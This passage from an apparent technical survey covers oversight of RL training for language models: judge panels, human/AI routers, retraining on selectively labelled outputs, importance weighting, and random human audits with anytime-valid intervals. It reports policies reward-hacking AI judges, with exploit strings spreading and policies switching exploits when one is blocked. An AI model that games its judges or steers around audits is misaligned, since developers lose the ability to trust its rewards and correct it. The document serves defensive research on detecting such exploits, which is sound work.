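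Zhou then gave the answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers from before training and, on average over three runs, 65% of those after training. In the run with the smallest increase, it accepted 55%. Independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have accepted 47%, so most of the failure came from wrong answers becoming more convincing to each judge separately.

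Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward made things worse. The panel then accepted 73% of the policy's wrong answers, and a Qwen3-14B judge not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

The damage was much smaller when the policy could reason normally. It answered 84% of problems correctly, and its acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by less than 9 points. This matches the earlier finding that exploits spread mainly on prompts where the policy rarely succeeds.

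### A router trained on agreement

A router needs to know how often the cheap judge is right. Developers without enough human labels might instead train it to predict how often the cheap judge agrees with a stronger one, which is easy to measure on any number of outputs. For accept-or-reject verdicts,

agreement = share where both are right + share where both are wrong.

Suppose both judges always accept a certain flaw, and 10% of the outputs in a region have it. On the remaining outputs, the judges agree on 95% and the cheap judge is right on 97%. Agreement in the region is then 95.5%, and the cheap judge is right on 87% of outputs. If training spreads the flaw to 60% of outputs, agreement rises to 98% while the cheap judge's accuracy falls to 39%.

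A router that learned from fresh agreement data would become more confident as the judge became less reliable, and would leave more of the region unchecked. This could have happened to a router that used Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges, because late in training both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b gave the policies high scores. Disagreement is still a good reason to send an output to a person. But to find errors the judges share, developers need some labels from another source, such as people, an answer key or a program that runs the code.

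### What a better judge does improve

Judge quality still matters. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school maths problems against judges that had no reference answers. The table shows the results for three Qwen2.5 judges and a 0.5B policy that started at 33% accuracy.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
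|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The largest judge prevented the collapse in accuracy, but size alone is a poor guide to a judge's reliability. Llama and OLMo judges of about the same size ended up accepting 76% and 89% of wrong answers. None of the judges in the study produced a clear gain in accuracy on new problems. When rewarded using the true answers, a 1.5B policy gained about 5 points, but the 0.5B policy still showed no clear gain.

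Wang also tested whether wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges would fool a Llama judge. Answers learned against the 1.5B judge rarely fooled it, while those learned against the 3B and 7B judges sometimes did. Some of the answers from the 7B runs were actually correct, but the answer checker had misread them. The result resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that exploits learned against the distilled reasoning judges also worked on gpt-oss-120b. A better judge may have fewer flaws, but a second judge seems more likely to share the ones that remain.

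Some judges are very hard to fool with known tricks. xVerify, a 0.5B model built to check answers against a reference, accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in six training runs. It is smaller than the judges that policies did exploit, so specialised training can matter more than size.

The largest improvement came from changing what the judge does. Zhou required the Qwen3-4B judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. When the judge instead solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and its verdict served as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

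Having the judge solve the problem first works if the judge can solve it and the program can check whether two final answers match. On programming tasks, a 1.7B judge that usually got the problem wrong did slightly worse when it had to commit to its own solution first. Open-ended requests have no single answer to match. Under Arena-Hard-V2's instructions for hard prompts, the judge must already write its own answer before comparing the two it is given, and Liu and colleagues' second Llama policy still scored 86.2% there.

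## Retraining the router and the reward model on what the policy now writes

Even with a good judge, developers will need to collect new human labels from time to time and retrain the router on them. But if people label only the outputs that the router sends them, the new labels contain no information about the outputs it leaves to the judge.

A bank that learns from its own lending has the same problem. It finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so its records can't show that it was wrong to turn someone down. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. For a router, the harmful mistake is leaving a bad output to a judge that accepts it, and no human ever labels that output.

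Suppose the policy writes 10,000 outputs between two retrainings. The router sends 2,000 of them to people, who disagree with the judge on 500. The judge is wrong on 1,200 of the other 8,000, or 15%, up from 3% of the outputs that only it checked when the run began. The 2,000 human labels used to retrain the router include the 500 errors but none of the 1,200. Retraining more often doesn't help, and neither does paying people to read more of what the same router selects.

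The retrained router's predictions for the 8,000 then depend on its design. A table of agreement rates keeps its old figure of 97%. A classifier extends whatever pattern it found in the human-checked region, which may not hold elsewhere. The worst option is to count every unchecked output as agreement, because the router then learns that the judge is never wrong on those outputs.

The gap closes only if people also label some outputs from the AI-judged region. If each of the 8,000 outputs there has a 5% chance of a human label, people read about 400 of them and find about 60 errors. Each error found represents 20 errors in the region, which gives the correct estimate of 1,200. If the developers pool all the human labels without this weighting, they get 560 errors in 2,400 outputs, or 23%, while the true rate over all 10,000 is 17%.

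### A retraining cycle

The cycle below combines standard survey-sampling methods with steps that researchers have tested separately, but apparently never together on a human/AI router.

1. Draw outputs from the current policy, on the prompts it is now training on, and have the judge score all of them.
2. Give every output a known chance of a human label, and never let that chance be zero. It might be 1 for outputs that the router sends to people and 0.05 for the rest. Store the chance with the output.
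3. Have people label the selected outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Record a 1 where they disagree with the judge and a 0 where they agree.
4. Set aside a random part of these labels for testing.
5. Refit the router on the remaining labels to predict disagreement.
6. Rank the outputs by predicted disagreement, and set the threshold so that the number above it fits the human budget.
7. Use the labels from step 4 to estimate how often the judge is wrong below the new threshold.

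In step 5, the router minimises

sum over labelled outputs of (1/eᵢ) × loss(dᵢ, predicted disagreement),

where eᵢ is the chance that output i had of getting a human label and dᵢ is the recorded 0 or 1. An output with a 5% chance enters the sum one time in twenty and then counts twenty times, so on average it counts once. The expected value of the sum is therefore the loss that the developers would have calculated if people had labelled everything.

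Step 7 needs the same weights, because the new AI-judged region mixes outputs from both sides of the old threshold. An output that used to go to people had a chance of 1, so it counts once, while one that already went to the judge counts twenty times.

The budget in step 6 limits how much people read, not how many errors remain. Suppose the refitted router again sends people 2,000 outputs, which now contain 900 of the 1,700 errors. The judge is still wrong on 800 of the other 8,000, or 10%, more than three times the rate at the start. The developers might then pay for more labels, withhold rewards from the worst groups of outputs or stop the run. If they only reset the threshold, they may never notice that they have this choice.

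When the AI judge is a reward model, developers can also retrain it on the same human labels. Retraining changes which outputs it gets wrong, so the disagreements recorded in step 3 no longer describe it. The human verdicts are still valid, so the developers can rescore the labelled outputs with the updated model and recompute the disagreements with little extra work. They should use outputs that the model didn't train on, since it will tend to agree with labels it has just learned. It therefore makes sense to update the reward model before fitting the router.

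### Four rounds of new labels

The most direct evidence on repeated retraining comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), a study with no router. It ran the full cycle of collecting preference pairs, fitting a reward model and training a policy four times in a row, with eight random seeds for nearly every set-up.

The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7B model labelled the better one. A new reward model, always starting from the same checkpoint, then learned from the labels, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty.

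Wolf and colleagues varied what carries over from one round to the next.

| What carries over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Latest round only; an equally large sample from all rounds; every pair so far | Using every pair worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only; average or lowest score of all so far; average of their parameters | Little difference for the 70M models |
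| Starting policy | Last round's policy; a blend of its parameters with those of its own starting point; the original fine-tuned model | Restarting from the original was most robust |

New labels on current outputs helped. In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats of KL from the original model collapsed to gold scores below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at that distance, however the developers had combined the pairs.

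Most of the advantage of keeping every pair probably comes from having more labels. By the fourth round, the reward model that kept every pair had been trained on 4,000 pairs, and the others on only 1,000 each. The model trained on 1,000 pairs sampled from all rounds did only slightly better than the one trained on the latest round alone. A test with 4,000 fresh pairs would have settled the question, but no set-up included one.

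Keeping old labels is also riskier for a router than for a reward model. A reward model reads the full text, and which of two answers is better doesn't change, but a router may see only a few features, and the judge's reliability on outputs with those features can change, as in the first section's example of wrong constants. If the judge agreed with people on 95%, 90%, 80% and then 60% of the outputs with the same features in four equally large rounds, the pooled labels give an agreement rate of about 81%, far above the current 60%. A router with coarse features should give recent labels more weight or use the training step as a feature.

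The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long training, which made the policy's answers so similar that the better reward model had little to reinforce. Blending the parameters brought steady improvement on average, but the worst runs didn't recover.

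A corrected reward model doesn't necessarily undo what the policy learned from the old one. For a divided pipeline, this suggests that once an exploit has spread, the developers should both retrain the router and go back to a policy from before the exploit. The restarted policy will again write outputs like those from early in the run. The router has to be right about these too, which is a reason to keep some of the old labels.

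### Why the gains level off

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Wolf and colleagues note that the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores was small by then, so there was less left to gain. Later rounds may also add less when developers keep every pair, because new pairs make up half of the data in the second round, a third in the third and a quarter in the fourth, so each round changes the reward model less.

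The gap never closed completely. Wolf and colleagues also put both reward models on the same scale and compared the distributions of their scores, not just the averages. In every round, the two distributions grew apart again once the policy had moved far enough. Each new reward model was accurate near the outputs it had learned from but became less accurate as further training moved the policy away from them, so retraining corrected the estimate only temporarily.

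Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues relate it to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later have to predict. In this sense, a reward model is stable if training a policy against it and then refitting it on that policy's outputs would produce the same reward model. Repeated refitting provably approaches a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. PPO doesn't satisfy this condition in general, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy.

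A router seems even less likely to satisfy that condition, because a small drop in predicted disagreement across the threshold moves a whole kind of output from people to the judge. People might check kind A while the policy exploits the judge on kind B. The retrained router then moves the human labels to B, and the policy goes back to exploiting A. Lyu and colleagues saw one step of this cycle when they blocked an exploit and the policy switched to another. If people keep labelling a few outputs of every kind, the developers at least have a chance to notice the cycle.

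The experiment avoided two difficulties of a divided pipeline. The 7B model gave consistent labels, which people often don't. And no router chose which of the policy's pairs were labelled, so the selective labels problem didn't arise.

### Reusing old labels with new weights

Human labels are expensive, so it would be useful if developers could correct for the policy's changes without new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, whose argument about early and late versions of the policy came up in the first section, proposes a way to do this, called OCRM. The idea is to refit the reward model on the old pairs but count a pair more heavily if the current policy is more likely to write it. For a pair of answers A and B, the importance weight is

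w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)],

where π_old is the policy that wrote the pairs. If the current policy is twice as likely to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. The probability that a person prefers A to B doesn't appear, because it is the same whichever policy wrote the answers. With unlimited data, the weighted old pairs give the same reward model as fresh pairs from the current policy would.

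Refitting after every policy update would take too much compute, so OCRM refits at a fixed interval, usually every 100,000 training samples. At each refit, it also makes the current policy the reference for the KL penalty, because the reward model should now be most accurate on that policy's outputs. On eight A100 GPUs, a refit took 52 minutes and a stage of policy training took 169 minutes. Two refits raised the total time from 549 to 653 minutes and required no human work.

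When summarising Reddit posts, again with a large reward model in place of people, a 1B Pythia policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO. With two refits, this rose to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. The changes were also tested separately, using a single seed.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimiser and value network | 60.0% |
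| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, one refit | 68.6% |
| OCRM, two refits | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model produced about two thirds of the gain. In a longer single-seed run, a third refit raised the win rate to 74.4% and a fourth to 74.9%, so the gains levelled off here as well.

The weights themselves probably contributed little. If every token in two 100-token answers becomes 5% more likely, the raw weight is about 17,000, and a few such pairs would dominate the fit. The language-model experiments therefore limited the ratios and raised them to the power of 0.001. No pair can then get a weight above 1.003, and a pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to write still gets 0.986, so only pairs that have become far less likely than that lose much influence. None of the ablations refitted the reward model with equal weights,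 so part of the remaining gain could come from training a reward model again. Raw weights worked well in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, but two dimensions are much easier to cover with samples than the space of possible texts.

### Outputs that nobody has sampled

Importance weighting requires the old policy to have given some probability to everything the new policy writes. Language models meet this requirement because they never give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a finite dataset contains only what the old policy actually wrote. The summarisation experiment had 278,496 pairs, or about 557,000 answers. If the old policy writes some bad kind of answer once in ten million attempts, a dataset of that size has about a 5% chance of containing even one example. If training then made that kind 10% of all outputs, the correct weight would be a million, but there would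 probably be no example to apply it to.

OCRM's error bound reflects the same difficulty. It grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight becomes 100 times as large, keeping the same bound takes about 10,000 times as many labels.

For a router, old labels need a correction for the policy's change and another for the old router's choices. Combining the two gives

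weight = [π_now(output) / π_old(output)] × 1/e,

where e is again the chance of a human label. This formula fails in two situations: when the old policy never wrote the output, and when the old router never let people see outputs of its kind. An early random audit prevents the second problem but not the first. The strings that Lyu and colleagues studied were so rare before the seeding that a thousand random human labels from that policy would most likely have included none of them.

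Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, tried to adapt a reward model to new outputs without labelling them. Their method, DIAL, trains the reward model on labelled data from one domain while pushing its internal representations of a second, unlabelled domain to match those of the first. In transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. In transfer from short arguments to full student essays, it raised the correlation with the true ratings only from 0.52 to 0.58, while a reward model trained with labels on the essays reached 0.86.

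Wu and Choudhury tested pairs of fixed domains in which people value much the same things. The approach is less promising when a policy exploits a judge. If a new kind of answer is bad because of a feature the old answers lacked, a method that makes old and new answers look alike may remove that feature. Unlabelled outputs can show that the policy has changed, but people still have to say whether the new outputs are good.

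### BayesianRouter: a router that learns during training

Developers could also update the router continuously instead of in rounds. BayesianRouter, from Wu and Lu's *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2026), does this. For each pair of answers, it chooses one of four small reward models, never a person, to label the pair, and the policy then trains on that label with DPO.

Before the policy starts training, the system learns from human labels. Wu and Lu took 50,402 pairs that people had labelled, ran all four reward models on them and recorded which ones were right. A small language model turns each prompt and its two answers into a vector, h. Each reward model also has a vector, and the router learns to make the product of that vector and h larger for reward models that are more likely to be right on that pair. It learns mainly from cases where one reward model was right and another wrong.

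During policy training, the router chooses reward models by Thompson sampling. It represents its uncertainty about each reward model's vector as a normal distribution, initially centred on the vector from the first stage. For each new pair, it draws a vector wₙ from the distribution for each reward model n and picks the reward model with the highest wₙ · h. A reward model with a mediocre but uncertain record sometimes gets a high draw, so the router keeps trying it. LinUCB, the method used in an earlier router, tended to settle on a single reward model after a few batches.

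After each choice, the router updates the chosen model's distribution with a reward of its own. This reward is not based on whether the label was correct, which nobody knows. It is the negative of the policy's DPO loss on the pair, rescaled. The loss is

log(1 + exp(−m)),

where m measures how much the policy already favours the answer labelled better over the other one, relative to the reference model. Suppose the policy favours answer A by 2. A reward model that also prefers A produces a loss of 0.13, and one that prefers B produces a loss of 2.13. The router therefore learns that the reward model preferring A was the better choice, even if B is the better answer.

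Wu and Lu acknowledge that this could favour "easy" reward models that agree with a flawed policy. They argue that Thompson sampling keeps selecting other reward models, which moves the policy away from any narrow range of outputs that a poor reward model favours, and the loss under that model then rises. They also argue that good reward models give more consistent labels, which leads to lower loss over time. But a judge can also be consistently wrong, as Qwen2.5-7B was when it kept accepting "Thought process:" throughout Lyu and colleagues' runs, and such a steady error would not raise the loss.

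They tested the choice of reward models by replaying 2,939 pairs with human labels, which the router couldn't see.

| Method | Pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Random choice of reward model | 84.5% |
| Router with online updates only | 85.7% |
| Best single reward model | 87.7% |
| Router with the offline stage only | 87.9% |
| Full BayesianRouter | 88.2% |

The online updates raised the offline router's score by 0.3 points, or about nine pairs. On their own, they did only slightly better than choosing at random and worse than always using the best reward model, although 2,939 pairs may be too few to learn from scratch. The benefit for trained policies was somewhat clearer, with the full system reaching 75.7% accuracy on school maths problems, compared with 74.7% for the offline router. But the replayed pairs came from a fixed benchmark, so the test doesn't show whether the router would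 detect a reward model becoming less reliable on the policy's own outputs.

This update signal could be harmful in a human/AI router. If people were added as a fifth source of labels after the policy had learned to exploit the AI judges, they would often prefer the answer that the policy disfavours, and their labels would produce high losses. The router would then learn to consult people less, just when their labels matter most. Wu and Lu did not test this, but it follows from the formula. A human/AI router should instead learn from whether the judge and the person disagreed.

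The updates also count old observations as much as new ones, and each observation makes the router more certain. In a simplified case with a weak starting estimate, suppose a source earns an average reward of 0.9 over 1,000 similar pairs, and the average then falls to 0.3. The router's estimate is still about 0.85 after another 100 pairs, and 0.70 after 500. Discounting old observations would make the router react faster, but its estimates would be noisier.

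### How quickly decision labels go stale

In *RSIgen*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent and an image generator together and measured how many old decisions become wrong when another part of the system learns. The agent decides whether to search the web for facts or reference pictures before drawing, and whether to accept, redo or edit the result. Labels for these decisions come from trying the options and having an automatic evaluator score the images.

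When the generator improves, some of these labels go stale, meaning that the old choice has become impossible or clearly worse than another. In one example, the score for drawing without a search rose from 0.38 to 0.75, while the score for drawing with a search stayed at about 0.82, so searching was hardly worthwhile any more. Liu and colleagues compared the generator before and after each of three updates on 200 requests, keeping the prompts, search results and random seeds the same. On average, an update made 17.0% of the labels for decisions before drawing stale, and 15.7% of the labels for decisions after drawing. The rate for decisions before drawing fell slowly over the three updates, from 19% to 15%.

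They then trained agents from the same starting point with the same amount of computation, some on the stale labels and some on refreshed ones. The agent scored 44.8 on a small benchmark before this training, 47.4 after training on stale labels, and 50.2 after training on refreshed ones. Replacing the stale labels roughly doubled the gain, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two final scores was 1.8 to 3.9 points.

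Refreshing the labels means trying the options again, which takes extra work. Liu and colleagues therefore ran another comparison, for one of the three updates, that gave each method a total budget of 100 units. One method was an agent that learned from its own attempts with the updated generator, without prepared labels.

| | Stale labels | Own attempts, updated generator | Refreshed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
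| Preparing labels | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Generating attempts | 65 | 74 | 55 |
| Updating the agent | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| Benchmark score | 47.2 | 49.1 | 50.0 |

Refreshed labels gave the best result, even though preparing them took a fifth of the budget. But the agent that learned from its own attempts closed about two thirds of the gap between the stale and refreshed results, so most of the benefit seems to come from current data of any kind.

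The agent's choice between searching and drawing directly resembles a router's choice between a person and an AI judge, since both decide whether a step is worth the extra resources. Unlike in router drift, the change was usually away from that step. Among the decisions before drawing whose best option changed, 52% went from searching to drawing directly and only 11% went the other way, so a stale label often led to an unnecessary search. A stale router that leaves exploited outputs to the judge does more damage, because those outputs are then rewarded.

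The labels also came from the same automatic evaluator throughout. If the generator had learned to exploit that evaluator, refreshing the labels would have passed the error on to the agent. Human raters preferred the full system to an earlier method, with a score of 70% for task completion, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing the labels. For a human/AI router, the human verdicts would be the expensive part of a refresh and could easily take more than a fifth of the budget.

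### When to retrain

The simplest schedule is to refit at fixed intervals, such as every 100 training steps. Developers then know the cost in advance and can book annotators. If each refit uses 1,000 new human labels, the same as the number of simulated labels in each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds, it costs at least $1,000 at Lambert's price. In a 300-step run, refitting every 100 steps means two refits before the end, and refitting every 25 steps means 11. Even every 25 steps may be too slow, since the second exploit in Lyu and colleagues' fastest run came 10 steps after the first.

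Frequent refits can also disrupt training. OCRM did better when it refitted after 100,000 samples than after 50,000 or 25,000, probably because PPO relies on a value network, which predicts future reward and has to start again whenever the reward model changes. GRPO has no value network, so it may not have this problem.

A second option is to retrain once the policy has moved a set KL distance from its version at the last retraining. Developers can estimate this distance by scoring new outputs with a saved copy of that version, which takes some computation but no human labels. This avoids retraining while the policy is barely changing. But most changes are harmless, and KL counts those too. A slight shift in style can add up to several nats over a long answer.

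In the first section's illustration, the KL distance was about 0.99 on the unsolvable prompts, where the flaw spread, and 0.44 on the others, where the policy mainly learned to answer correctly. If unsolvable prompts make up a tenth of the data, exploitation contributes about 0.10 to the overall figure and real improvement about 0.39. An alarm based on the overall figure would therefore react mainly to the policy's improvement. KL would be more useful if it were calculated separately for prompts the policy rarely solves.

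The remaining option is to retrain when random human audits of the AI-judged region find too many errors. Only this trigger responds to the router's actual mistakes. Suppose the judge's error rate there is normally 2%, and six or more errors in a batch of 100 audits trigger retraining. Each batch would then have about a 1.5% chance of triggering retraining at the normal error rate, and a 94% chance if the rate rose to 10%. Five audits per step would cost at least $1,500 over 300 steps, and most of the labels could also be used to refit the router.

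Audit alarms are slow. At five audits per step, 100 audits take 20 steps, and the policy keeps training while people read. If the labels take a day to come back, a short run may be over before the alarm sounds. Pausing the run until the labels come back avoids this but leaves expensive hardware idle.

A reasonable compromise would be to monitor KL, which is easy to measure, and run extra audits on hard prompts when it rises there. Developers could use the audit results to decide whether to refit, with a fixed maximum interval between refits in case both checks miss something. Nobody seems to have compared these schedules on a human/AI router. Whichever schedule they choose, developers should save copies of the policy often so that they can return to one from before an exploit.

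## Auditing a random share of what the AI judge decides

Developers can measure the AI judge's errors more or less precisely, depending on how they divide random human checks between outputs the router flags as doubtful and outputs it leaves unflagged. Suppose the policy has written 10,000 outputs, and the router flags 2,000 as doubtful and leaves the other 8,000 to the AI judge. The developers give each flagged output a 20% chance of a human check and each unflagged output a 1% chance. People read 400 flagged outputs and find that the judge was wrong on 80. They also read 80 unflagged outputs and find that it was wrong on 4.

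Without weights, the sample has 84 errors in 480 outputs, or 17.5%. This estimate is far too high because doubtful outputs make up a fifth of the set but five sixths of the sample. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this using the weights from the retraining cycle, so each error counts as 5 among the doubtful outputs and 100 among the trusted ones. This gives 400 errors in each group, or 800 in total, for an error rate of 8%.

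Half of the judge's errors would then be in the trusted group. But four errors are weak evidence, and one more would have raised the overall estimate to 9%. An exact 95% interval for the trusted group's error rate is about 1.4% to 12.3%, or roughly 110 to 980 errors.

### Correcting a prediction with audits

Weighting alone ignores what the developers already know about the outputs that nobody read. Let m be a prediction, perhaps from the router, of the chance that the judge is wrong on an output. Let Y be 1 if a person would disagree with the judge and 0 otherwise. Let π be the output's chance of an audit, and let R be 1 if people audit it and 0 if they don't. Each output then contributes

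m + (R/π)(Y − m),

and the average over all outputs estimates the error rate. An unread output contributes only its prediction. An audited output also contributes a correction, scaled up to stand for similar outputs that nobody read. R/π is 1 on average, so the two m's cancel on average and leave Y. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the predictions are.

Suppose the router still predicts errors on 20% of the doubtful outputs and, based on figures from early in training, 1% of the trusted ones. Its predictions add up to 480 errors. The doubtful audits found 80 errors, as predicted, so they add no correction. The trusted audits found 4 errors where the router predicted 0.8, and the difference of 3.2, multiplied by 100, adds 320. The total is again 800. An outdated router does not bias the estimate, as long as the developers know each output's chance of an audit and select outputs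 at random according to those chances.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, built a method for collecting labels around this estimate, which statisticians call augmented inverse-propensity weighting. With n independent outputs, its variance is

(1/n) × [variance of Y + average of (Y − m)² × (1/π − 1)].

The first term would remain even if people read every output, because the outputs are a sample of what the policy might write. The second term comes from reading only some of them. The factor 1/π − 1 is 4 when the chance of an audit is 20%, and 99 when it is 1%. In the example, even with m set to each group's true error rate, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the trusted group accounts for about 95% of the variance.

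### Uniform or targeted audits

For a given number of audits, the variance is smallest when π is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. If the judge has a chance p of being wrong, that size is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.40 for the doubtful outputs and 0.22 for the trusted ones. A trusted output should therefore have a little over half the audit chance of a doubtful one, but in the example it has only a twentieth.

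The table compares four ways to spend the same 480 audits, assuming true error rates of 20% and 5%.

| Rule for drawing audits | Doubtful outputs read | Trusted outputs read | Standard error | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 1%, as above | 400 | 80 | 1.99 points | 84 |
| Same chance for every output | 96 | 384 | 1.21 points | 38 |
| Best rule, with the true error rates | 151 | 329 | 1.16 points | 47 |
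| Best rule, with an outdated 1% for trusted outputs | 240 | 240 | 1.24 points | 60 |

Uniform auditing is nearly as precise as the best rule, and slightly more precise than that rule when it uses the router's outdated figure. However, the heavily targeted rule finds more than twice as many errors as uniform auditing, which matters if people also correct the labels the policy trains on. It therefore seems sensible to budget separately for human checks that correct labels and random audits that measure the judge.

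Experiments on fixed data also give mixed support for targeting. Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels than classical sampling that uses no predictions. But they warn that a model may make a badly wrong prediction with near-total confidence. Such an item has a tiny chance of being audited, so it gets a huge weight if someone does read it. They therefore mix the targeted rule with uniform sampling, half and half by default when labels arrive one at a time.

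*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also describe the original framework as brittle when those scores are noisy, and learn a smoother labelling rule from the data. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, used Zrnic and Candès' public code to rerun one of their experiments, on a post-election survey. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the half-and-half mix. On three other datasets, the intervals from uniform sampling were comparable and often narrower.

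*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing method that depends heavily on uncertainty scores. The method estimates whether each of a judge's preferences agrees with people's, uses human-checked comparisons to update its estimates for similar ones, and sends uncertain comparisons for review. This is a reasonable way to clean up a fixed collection of comparisons. When the policy is changing, though, the method would probably have the same weakness as the fixed uncertainty router, which is that new exploits that look familiar would get little review.

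### AAELI's audit floor

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines targeted audits with a guaranteed minimum. Its method, AAELI, estimates the average of a human label over a stream of items, using several cheap AI judges' verdicts as predictors. The label could be whether a person agrees with a particular judge.

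AAELI starts by auditing every item with the same chance until it has at least 30 human labels. It then uses the audited items, weighted by 1/π, to learn two things about a new item: the expected human label, m, and its standard deviation, σ, which is large where the human label is hard to predict. The chance of an audit is

π = σ/τ, but never below the floor or above 1.

The method sets τ so that the average chance of an audit matches the budget. This needs no extra human labels, because σ is available for every item. The experiments used a random forest, refitted every 50 items, to learn m and σ.

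Most runs had an audit floor of 5% and an average audit rate of 10% to 20%. The floor kept any audited item from counting for more than 20. It also helps a router catch new exploits. Both m and σ come from past audits, so if the policy finds a new exploit among outputs with a low σ, σ will stay low until someone reads an example. The floor gives every such output some chance of being audited.

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that leaderboards that rank language models using an imperfect AI judge also need some continued random sampling for the rankings to remain statistically valid. Their sampling chooses which pairs of models people compare, so the result doesn't determine how many outputs a training team should audit.

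AAELI also learns from past audits how to use m. If the predictions are consistently too high or too close together, it rescales them before applying the correction. This rescaling seems to matter more than which items are audited. On synthetic data, AAELI's inference with uniform audits needed 36% fewer human labels than standard prediction-powered inference to reach an interval 0.07 wide. Choosing audits with AAELI's own rule instead reduced the number of labels by another 10% at a width of 0.06. Gao and colleagues built this data so that a fifth of the items were much harder to predict, which should favour targeted audits.

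The other targeting rules they tried did no better than uniform auditing. Auditing items on which the AI judges were undecided worked about as well, and auditing items on which the judges disagreed was markedly worse. The poor result for disagreement fits the earlier finding that strong judges often make the same mistakes, since a rule that targets disagreement rarely selects those items.

Gao and colleagues also tested the method with bad judges. In one test they raised the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.16 to 0.82, and in another they made all the judges fail together on about 8% of items. AAELI's intervals still contained the true value at least 95% of the time. The random draws keep the intervals valid, so worse judges only make the estimate less precise.

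### Intervals that allow repeated looks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a single look at the data. Developers monitoring a training run look repeatedly, and each look is another chance of a false alarm. The audit alarm in the previous section goes off when a batch of 100 has six or more errors, which has about a 1.5% chance of happening when the error rate is normal. With five audits per step, a 300-step run has 15 batches, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%.

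Common practice can have a much higher false-alarm rate. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied teams that use an AI judge to monitor a language-model product. A standard significance test at the 5% level, repeated on a rolling window after every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. Developers can therefore check the interval as often as they like and stop auditing whenever it is narrow enough. AAELI builds its sequence from bets. For each candidate error rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the rate is wrong, on terms that would be fair if it were right.

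For a simple version, take a candidate rate of 2% and plain random audits. Let the gambler's money grow by a factor of 5.9 after each error and shrink by a factor of 0.9 after each correct verdict. If the true rate is 2%, the average factor is

0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1,

so the game is fair. The chance that a gambler in a fair game ever turns one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the game lasts. The method can therefore reject 2% once the gambler has 20 dollars, and the candidates that it has not rejected form the interval. If the true rate is 10%, the money typically grows by about 8.6% per audit, which is enough to reach 20 dollars in about 36 audits.

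In AAELI, the bets use the corrected estimate instead of raw errors. Zrnic and Candès had already described how to build such sequences from their estimate. Gao and colleagues added the learned rescaling of the predictions and proved that learning it along the way loses essentially no precision in large samples.

One test of AAELI estimated how often a DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge agreed with people on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two language models. The judge agreed with them about 62% of the time. Three cheaper models provided the predictions. To get an interval 0.10 wide, AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method, from *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. For a width of 0.08, AAELI saved about 260 labels.

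The saving of about 21% is useful, but an interval 0.10 wide, roughly 57% to 67%, is still wide. Keeping the interval valid at any time also requires more labels. A plain random sample of about 360 labels, examined once at a planned time, would give an ordinary interval of the same width. In the synthetic tests, AAELI's interval after 10,000 items was 0.034 wide when built for a single look and 0.054 wide when it had to be valid throughout. A team that checks only at a few planned points may do better with ordinary intervals adjusted for that number of looks.

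### How many audits it takes to see an exploit

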